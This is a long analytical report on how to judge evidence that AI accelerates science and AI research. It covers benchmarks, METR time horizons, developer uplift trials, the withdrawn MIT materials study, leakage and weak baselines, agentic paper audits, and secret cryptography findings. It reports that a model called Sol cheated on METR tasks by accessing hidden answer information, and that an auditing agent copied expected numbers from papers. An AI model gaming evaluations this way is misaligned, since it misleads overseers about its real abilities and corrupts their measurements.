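
Most evidence about agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, but benchmarks can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main tests of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a report of each problem and edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the edit works.

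In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the hidden tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. In an invented example, the task is to show an error message when a file is missing, but the hidden test accepts only the words "File not found", so a model that writes "No such file" fails despite solving the problem.

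Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors do not simply cancel out. A model that has seen the original solution will know to write "File not found", so it can pass a faulty test through memory rather than skill. This makes very high scores hard to interpret. In May, Import AI (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% and considered the benchmark effectively saturated, but still called it a reliable guide to coding ability. That is reasonable for the large rise in scores over several years, but leakage alone could explain a difference of two or three points between today's best models.

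### METR's time horizons

METR avoids a fixed ceiling of 100% by measuring tasks in human time. It records how long skilled people take over each task, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* hours is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With *h* = 8 and β = 1, a model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

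| When measured | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best public model | About 1 hour |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (plausible range 5.3 to 66) |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours (5 to 40), if cheating counts as failure |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

In their November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise every year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

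The same report warns that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Sol, the model that achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, is an example. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, for example by accessing hidden information about the expected answers. Counting those attempts as failures gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

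Long tasks are also scarce. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that people could do most of METR's original tasks in eight hours or less, so the best models soon failed few of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars. According to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR has therefore had to estimate the human time for many long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. The November figure was only slightly above 24 hours, but it came from a different set of tasks.

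Outsiders who reanalysed METR's data trust the trend more than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

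Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are far beyond the 2-to-30-minute range, so the finding is no reason to discount their recent progress.

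A more serious limit is that the results depend on the kind of task. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures, but noted that all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train on the result. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness can shrink.

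Models also fell short on ordinary work when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six of them real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths projected from METR's data with the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside AI companies. The projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's projections convert scores on a general index into task lengths, which may account for part of the gap, so the comparison does not directly test METR's measurements.

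At METR's rate, time horizons more than doubled between the summer, when Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8, and late November. Nobody has shown that research judgement improves at the same pace, and finding out will require repeating the two studies. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use newer models on a larger set of papers. Epoch will need a different human-invented method each time, because SDPO stopped being a fair test of invention once new models had been trained on text about it.

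## Does AI speed up research as much as reported?

Most researchers who use AI still direct the work themselves, so the important figure for them is uplift, the gain in speed or output from using AI compared with working without it. Reports of uplift have often been unreliable. The most celebrated study of AI in a laboratory used data that the author's university does not trust, and experienced programmers in a 2025 trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. AI tools have improved greatly since then. By late 2026 there was reasonable evidence that AI had sped up progress at one leading company, though by far less than the speedup its staff report in their own work.

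### The materials laboratory study

In late 2024, a year after the A-Lab and GNoME announcements, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) seemed to have measured what AI does for working scientists. His paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), described a research laboratory at a large, unnamed American company, where scientists entered the properties they wanted, an AI tool proposed compounds, and the scientists chose which ones to make.

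According to the paper, the company gave the tool to 1,018 scientists in 221 teams. It randomly assigned the teams to three waves about six months apart, starting in May 2022, so Toner-Rodgers could compare teams that had the tool with teams still waiting for it. He reported that the tool led scientists to discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents, and that prototypes containing new materials rose by 17%. He also reported that output rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists, while the bottom third gained little. He said the best scientists gained more because they could tell which suggestions were worth testing.

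These results were attractive because random assignment rules out many other explanations, and because patents and prototypes are closer to useful inventions than benchmark scores. Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* lists The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic among the outlets that covered the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that two of MIT's leading economists praised the paper and that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it.

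The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked for their guidance, came to doubt the research and took their concerns to MIT, which reviewed them in February 2025. That May, MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. According to an editor's note to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), the server removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements.

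MIT kept its detailed findings confidential, citing student privacy, so it has not said publicly whether the laboratory exists, whether the experiment took place or where the numbers came from.

Several details in the paper could have prompted these questions earlier. The company was supposedly using an AI materials generator on a large scale in May 2022, well before Microsoft published MatterGen, a model of the same general kind. About half of the scientists worked on polymers and biomaterials, which mostly lack a regularly repeating structure, yet 64% of the new materials were crystals. A student had also obtained from one company its test results, input costs, dismissal records and 1.6 million work-log entries. Each detail was possible but unusual enough to justify a call to the company.

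Contacting the company's head of research directly, in confidence, would have been more useful to an editor than requesting the data. A referee could have used the data to rerun the analysis, but invented records can reproduce published figures exactly. The head of research's reply would have shown whether the laboratory, the tool and the random assignment were real. The 44% figure might still have been wrong, but any remaining dispute would have been about the analysis.

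Anyone who knew the company's name could also have checked its patent applications, since American applications normally become public after 18 months. The typical scientist reportedly filed 0.16 applications a year, so the whole group would have filed up to about 160 a year.

This study provides no reliable evidence of how much AI helps materials scientists, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than 44%. The study's failure does not show that AI is useless to them.

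### Three sources of error

Even an honest researcher with real data can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up research, partly because people choose when to use it. Suppose an engineer uses AI for easy tasks, which take two hours each, and does hard ones alone in six hours each. AI seems to make the work three times faster, even if the easy tasks would have taken two hours without it. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI removes this error if people accept their assignments.

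AI can produce more output without speeding up research. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. But if engineers take as long to check that code as they would have taken to write it, they save no time.

Epoch AI tried to measure effort instead. It had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each change that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days included more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

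Self-reports of how much AI speeds up work are hard to trust. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI tools had made their work three times faster, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The gap could arise because people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

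Errors in reported uplift also affect forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) subtracts one from the uplift that AI gives programmers and extrapolates how quickly the remainder doubles. If programmers report an uplift of 2 but the true uplift is 1.5, the remainder should be 0.5 instead of 1, and the forecast is one doubling time too early.

### METR's trials with programmers

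METR's staff knew about the gap between belief and measurement from their own 2025 experiment. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks they intended to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

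Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

This result is dated. It applies to experts working on software they knew very well, using models far weaker than today's best. It is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds up their own work or slows it down.

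METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) published the results the following February:

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

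Both intervals for the second trial are consistent with no effect. METR nevertheless thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave programmers less reason to take part.

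A trial can miss a large speed-up if participants hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts five of them to two hours each but makes no difference to the others. AI would reduce the total from 100 hours to 60. If the programmer submits only the five tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will show no speed-up.

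A reanalysis found a hint of this pattern in the tasks that programmers did submit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks for which the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The programmers could therefore partly predict where AI would help more, even if they exaggerated the savings.

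Timing had also become unreliable, because some programmers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, and could not easily say how long one task had taken. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks that participants cannot choose. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to join.

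### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

Even a perfect measurement of coding speed would not measure the speed of research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 40 spent on coding and 60 on choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding five times faster, coding takes 8 hours and the project takes 68, so the project as a whole is only about 1.5 times as fast.

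In general, if coding takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even if AI made coding instant, 60 hours of other work would remain, so the speed-up in this example cannot exceed a factor of about 1.7. To double the speed of the project, AI would also have to cut those 60 hours to 42. That may be harder than writing code, because the wait for an experiment depends on how many processors the company has.

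The calculation assumes that researchers do the same work as before. They may instead use the saved time to test more ideas or to try experiments that once needed too much programming. The project might then take almost as long but produce a better result, so measuring only time would miss the gain.

### Google DeepMind's report and its chief's remarks

The amount of code AI writes may reveal little about how much it speeds up research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. The primary document is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), an internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini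 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

Google holds the data behind the index, so outsiders cannot check how it chose the tests or fitted the trend. A single model above the trend could be a chance result or the start of an acceleration. If good ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, so a steady trend doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing.

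At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster launch schedule (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

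Release dates are a poor measure of research speed. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they may share much of their development. A company can also release finished models whenever it suits the business. Google holds any records that would show how much of the work AI did.

The October finding and the November remarks can both be true. Google's report compared progress with an earlier trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu named a cause of progress but did not say how fast progress would have been without it. His remarks are therefore weak evidence that the trend has changed.

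### The estimate for Anthropic

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a much stronger claim about Anthropic in November 2026, estimating that AI had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group based its estimate on METR's assessment of Anthropic, without access to the private data behind that assessment.

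METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

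METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to the AI Futures figure.

Each input could be wrong. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and so exaggerated the later rise. With 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.3. The 80% figure is a judgement, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers. Scripps News left out this limit in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which summarised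 the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

A company can improve its models faster by buying more processors, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025 than a year later.

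The estimate surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They looked for faults in their model and moved their forecasts earlier, and all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That the estimate was so unexpected is also a reason to check it, especially when so much of the evidence is private.

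### From a twofold acceleration to a tenfold uplift

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold uplift from the company's internal models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this could be consistent with progress that is only about twice as fast.

Models improve because companies use more computing power in training and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the contribution from computing power stays the same, doubling the total to four requires better methods to contribute three units, three times as much as before. If methods were already the larger source, a smaller increase would be enough, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

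Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of finding better methods grows with the square root of each. If computing power stays the same, increasing that rate to two to three times its original level takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labour.

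The match with the staff's twelve is suggestive, but it relies on a simple model and on self-reports, which METR's first trial showed can be badly wrong. A smaller uplift would be enough to double progress if labour matters more than experiments, but even a tenfold uplift could not do so if researchers mostly wait for processors. Cotra stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

The exact size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI plausibly explains the change. In a document made public in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one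 of the leading indicators in the private version of that document. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the benchmark scores alone cannot show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

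## How common are these failures across AI-for-science?

Famous disputes are a poor guide to how often AI-for-science claims fail, because people look hardest at claims that are surprising or come from a large company. Surveys of many papers are a better guide, and in several fields, researchers who systematically reviewed the published work found serious flaws in most of it. But nobody has measured the rate for AI-for-science as a whole, and the most detailed surveys cover older machine-learning methods. These surveys also show how honest researchers can end up overstating their results.

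### Test data that overlap with training data

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews that had found data leakage and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its latest update in May 2024.

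The list includes only reviews that found errors, so its total of 648 papers can't be used to calculate a failure rate. One review of 171 law papers accounts for 156 of the 648. Twenty of the 41 reviews report both how many papers they examined and how many had errors. In those twenty, the share with errors ranges from 15% to 100%, and is above half in eleven. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published on AI Snake Oil, that the total is a vast underestimate, because most fields have never been searched thoroughly.

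Leakage happens easily because researchers usually make a test set by putting aside some of the data they already have. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 brain scans from 200 patients, five each, and a researcher picks 200 scans at random for the test. Nearly every patient in the test set will also appear in the training set, so a program can score well by recognising patients instead of the disease. The researcher should have picked 40 patients at random and put aside all their scans, so that no patient appeared in both sets.

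For their own example, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars. They found leakage in four, all of which compared complex machine-learning models with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One team had filled gaps in its data using the training and test sets together, which can carry information from one to the other. Two more had wrongly reused a data set with gaps already filled, and the fourth had given its model variables that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. They found the errors only by going through the code, and reading the papers would not have revealed any of them.

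### Baselines that get less care than the new method

Weak baselines are at least as common in one branch of physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and compared its speed with a standard solver. They excluded papers on one popular technique that experts already knew was slow. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver, and 60 of those (79%) used a weak baseline.

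They judged each comparison by two rules: the standard solver must be efficient for the problem, and the comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time. Many papers broke the second rule. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds and is off by 0.1%, while a neural network takes one second and is off by 2%. On a coarser grid, the solver might take half a second and be off by the same 2%. The network would then be slower at equal accuracy, even though the original comparison makes it look a hundred times faster.

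McGreivy and Hakim then tested ten of the papers against stronger baselines, and the standard solver performed better in seven cases. One method that its developers had reported as a thousand times faster was ten times slower. Another thousandfold gain shrank to sevenfold, which is still useful. These ten were mostly highly cited papers on simple problems, so they are not a random sample.

A weak baseline may be unintentional. Someone who has spent a year on a new method knows how to tune it, but may run the older method with its default settings. Weak baselines also affected research on product recommendation. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* describes a 2019 attempt by Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach to reproduce 18 papers on neural networks for this task. They reproduced seven with reasonable effort, and better-tuned older methods could beat six of the seven. Much the same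 happened in chip placement when critics improved Google's annealing baseline.

### Failures that nobody reports

Even with fair tests and strong baselines, published results can mislead if teams don't report failures. Suppose 100 teams each try a new AI method. Ten of the methods are better than the baseline, and the tests detect eight of them. The other 90 are no better, but one in ten of these, or nine, passes the test by luck. If only the teams with good results publish, readers see 17 successes, and nine of them, more than half, are false.

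McGreivy and Hakim found signs of this in their own field. Only four of the 82 papers they reviewed reported that machine learning had performed worse than the standard solver. In a separate random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned good or bad results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones.

McGreivy and Hakim's best evidence comes from physics-informed neural networks, a technique they had excluded. Researchers who use these networks generally know that they are slower than standard solvers. In a random sample of 60 papers using them, seven reported the speed comparison, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard solvers, 61 said so in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence, not proof, because other differences between the two groups of papers might contribute.

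### Predicting the effects of gene changes

A more recent case in biology is still disputed. Several groups have trained large "foundation models" on data from millions of single cells, partly hoping to predict what happens when someone switches a gene on or off. A good model would save laboratories many experiments.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with baselines that they had made simple on purpose. One test used cells in which experimenters had raised the activity of two genes at once. The baseline just adds the two separate effects:

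prediction for A and B together = (level after A) + (level after B) − (normal level)

The baseline adds the separate effects of A and B. If another gene's level, measured on a log scale, is normally 5 but rises to 7 after A and to 6 after B, the baseline predicts 8 after both. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline. The baseline cannot predict when two genes together will do more or less than their separate effects suggest, but none of the models identified those cases better than a second baseline that always predicts no change.

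Some of the models are also supposed to predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in the training data. None of those tested consistently beat the average of the training results. Only a simple linear model first trained on another set of gene-change experiments consistently beat that average.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, which makes careless use of the models a less likely explanation. They suggest that some of the earlier successes came from easy comparisons. In the paper that introduced scGPT, one of the foundation models, the linear baseline seems to have predicted no change for any gene not in its training data. Their own study was limited to four data sets, all from cancer cells, and three of the seven models were not designed for this task. But in *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) also found that simple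 averages did about as well as three existing methods on ten data sets.

The main reply is that the usual scores are at fault. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, argue that a model can score well by predicting the average every time. If a gene change affects only 20 genes out of 1,000, a prediction that misses all 20 and gets the other 980 right has a small average error but no scientific value. They propose giving more weight to the genes that change. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the bad results stem largely from the scores rather than the models.

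The criticism of the scores is sound, but it doesn't show that the original claims were right. In the two-gene test, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also scored the models on only the genes that changed most, with the same overall result. *Signal, Bounds, and Baselines* (2026) tested models on seven data sets using the kind of weighting the critics wanted. Complex models, including foundation models, often still did no meaningfully better than linear ones. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, says of the newer comparisons that "the jury is still out". *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that every model tested could roughly predict a cell's overall state after a gene change. Predicting how that state had changed remained difficult, especially in the largest data set.

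### AI systems that check papers in bulk

Checking papers used to take so much skilled work that surveys stayed small. AI agents now do it by the hundred, though the audits so far differ a great deal in what they checked:

- Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, compared papers with their code.
- Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, describes a 19-day contest in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from a leading machine-learning conference.
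- Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, checked papers before publication, with the authors' help.
- *RECLAIM* (2026) set four agents to work on the same machine-learning papers.
- Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, had an agent redo calculations from computational physics.
- Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two agents on published social science.

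| Audit | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iversen and colleagues | 100, at random | 87 released code; for 8, the agent found the code behind every result it traced |
| Abid | 2,226 that participants picked | 266 fully reproduced; 23% had a falsified or contested claim |
| Dong and colleagues | 36 accepted by one conference | 48 of 133 tables and figures checked successfully |
| *RECLAIM* | 100, with four attempts each | 73 of 400 attempts succeeded |
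| Huang | 111 that used one physics program | 75.8% of the claims attempted came within 5% |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 54 chosen in advance as suitable | 93.4% of tasks for one agent, 62.1% for the other |

The low figures don't measure how many papers are wrong. A check can fail because the data are private or a full run costs too much, and 68 of the 85 failed checks in Dong and colleagues' audit gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. Three of the 48 successful checks still turned up something that needed explaining or fixing. In *RECLAIM*, the agents succeeded in only 13 of 132 attempts when the original code was unavailable. The four models tested were not among the year's strongest, so a better agent might have reproduced more of the papers.

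The high figures should also be read carefully. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that people had already reproduced three times, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Their percentages therefore measure how well the agents perform, not how reproducible social science is. The ten impossible tasks are the most useful part for anyone planning an audit. Claude Code recognised all ten when it had only the data and code, but its score fell to 63% when it could also read the published paper. It tended to copy the expected number from the paper, so an agent checking a result should not see the published answer first.

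Agents also make false accusations. In the contest Abid describes, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. An automated judge issued the verdicts, and Hugging Face (2026), which ran the contest, gave equal points for refuting a claim and fully reproducing it. According to Dong and colleagues, the organisers withdrew one refutation after finding that it compared running times in different units. Other findings held up, including that a theorem was flawed, and some authors have begun to correct their papers.

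Iversen and colleagues have the only random sample among the six. They had eleven researchers check 120 of the agent's findings, and the researchers judged 10% of them wrong or trivial. Most of the problems in the papers were missing code and differences between what a paper described and what its code did. This suggests that recent machine-learning papers more often leave out part of their evidence than report something a checker can show to be false.

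AI-for-science may be no worse than other computational research, since papers without any machine learning have similar problems. Huang's agent raised substantive concerns about 47 of the 111 physics papers, nearly all of them only after running a calculation. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 study that tried to reproduce 204 computational papers from the journal *Science* and succeeded with only 26%.

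### AlphaFold and the value of an outside test

None of these rates applies directly to what AI systems produced in 2026. Leakage and weak baselines distort claims that one method predicts better or runs faster than another. They cannot make a theorem false once Lean has accepted its proof, although unreported failures still hide how often a system succeeds in mathematics. The older surveys are a reasonable starting point for judging a new claim that an AI system predicts materials or trains models better than existing methods, because the claim can go wrong in the same ways.

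Google DeepMind made a claim of that kind about AlphaFold, its system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the claim held up. The main reason for confidence is CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold won by a wide margin in 2020. DeepMind released the program the next year, and biologists have since compared its predictions with many newly measured structures.

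McGreivy and Hakim present CASP as a model for other fields because the problem was hard for existing methods, experimenters could verify the answers, and biologists agreed that solving it would be valuable. The contest also addresses the usual sources of overstatement. Entrants can't train on the protein structures they are asked to predict, because those are still unpublished. Rival teams enter their own methods and have strong reason to tune them well. The organisers score poor predictions as well as good ones.

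Few machine-learning papers face an independent test like CASP, because the team that builds the model usually also chooses the test, the baseline and the results to report. Even CASP measured only how accurately AlphaFold predicted protein structures. The claim that AlphaFold speeds up drug discovery needs separate evidence from drug development.

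## Can a claim be credited when its evidence is withheld?

CASP could test AlphaFold fairly because its organisers held the answers and did the scoring. Many claims about advanced AI come from a company that holds the model, the test, the record of failed attempts and sometimes the result. An evaluator can still give such a claim some credit, especially if someone with access and little to gain has checked it, but only for the part that person checked. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are very probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much of the work AI did.

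### The case for private evidence and the case against it

Companies often have good reasons to withhold evidence. Their training methods are trade secrets, their best models may stay unreleased for months, and publishing some results would help attackers. An evaluator who ignores all private evidence will learn about new abilities late, especially the most dangerous ones.

Companies also back some private claims with expensive decisions, as Google did when it used its agent's layouts in its own chips. Such a decision is good evidence that the company believes the claim. A false claim is also risky, because employees, customers or governments may expose it later.

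When evidence is withheld, outsiders cannot tell a strong result from a selected one, because a company can run twenty tests and publish only the best score without lying. An expensive decision to use a product also does not prove everything the company says about it, since a method can be good enough to use without beating every rival.

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these considerations:

odds after the announcement = odds before × (chance of the announcement if the claim is true) / (chance of it if the claim is false)

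The weight of any private claim depends on how easily the company could have made it if it were false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator starts by giving a claimed ability a one-in-five chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 4. The company would announce the ability 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not, because one of its many private tests would probably look good. The announcement triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If an outside check would stop nine out of ten false announcements, the odds rise to 30 to 4, or 88%.

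### The weaknesses in cryptography

In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI companies were hiding discoveries about encryption. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that the companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that they were not. The public had no evidence to decide between the two views.

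On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement by the two companies. They wrote that their researchers had separately found the flaws in recent months, that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, and that they had promptly told the US government. The flaws do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

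OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the cryptographic algorithms in which they found flaws, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the flaws only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the algorithms or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

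The case for secrecy is about as strong as it could be when a paper claims a method for breaking widely used encryption. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and a published method could help attackers throughout that time. Even naming the vulnerable algorithm would tell them where to look.

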